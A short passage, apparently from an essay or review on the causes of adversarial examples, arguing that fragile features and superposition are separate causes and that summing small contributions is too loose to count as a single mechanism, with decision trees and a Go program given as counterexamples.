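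Two of the examples above also show that fragile features and superposition can each produce adversarial examples without the other, so neither can be the common cause. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, the compressed networks had adversarial examples even though every feature was real evidence that a robust classifier could use. In Tsipras and colleagues' data, every highly accurate classifier has adversarial examples, even one with a separate dimension for each feature.

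Several of these explanations involve many small contributions that add up, whether from weak features, overlapping classes, or thousands of pixels in a nearly linear network. This similarity may explain why gradient search works on so many kinds of model. But it is too loose to count as a single mechanism, and it does not fit the decision tree that fails when a few pixels change or the Go program that fails when two stones appear.
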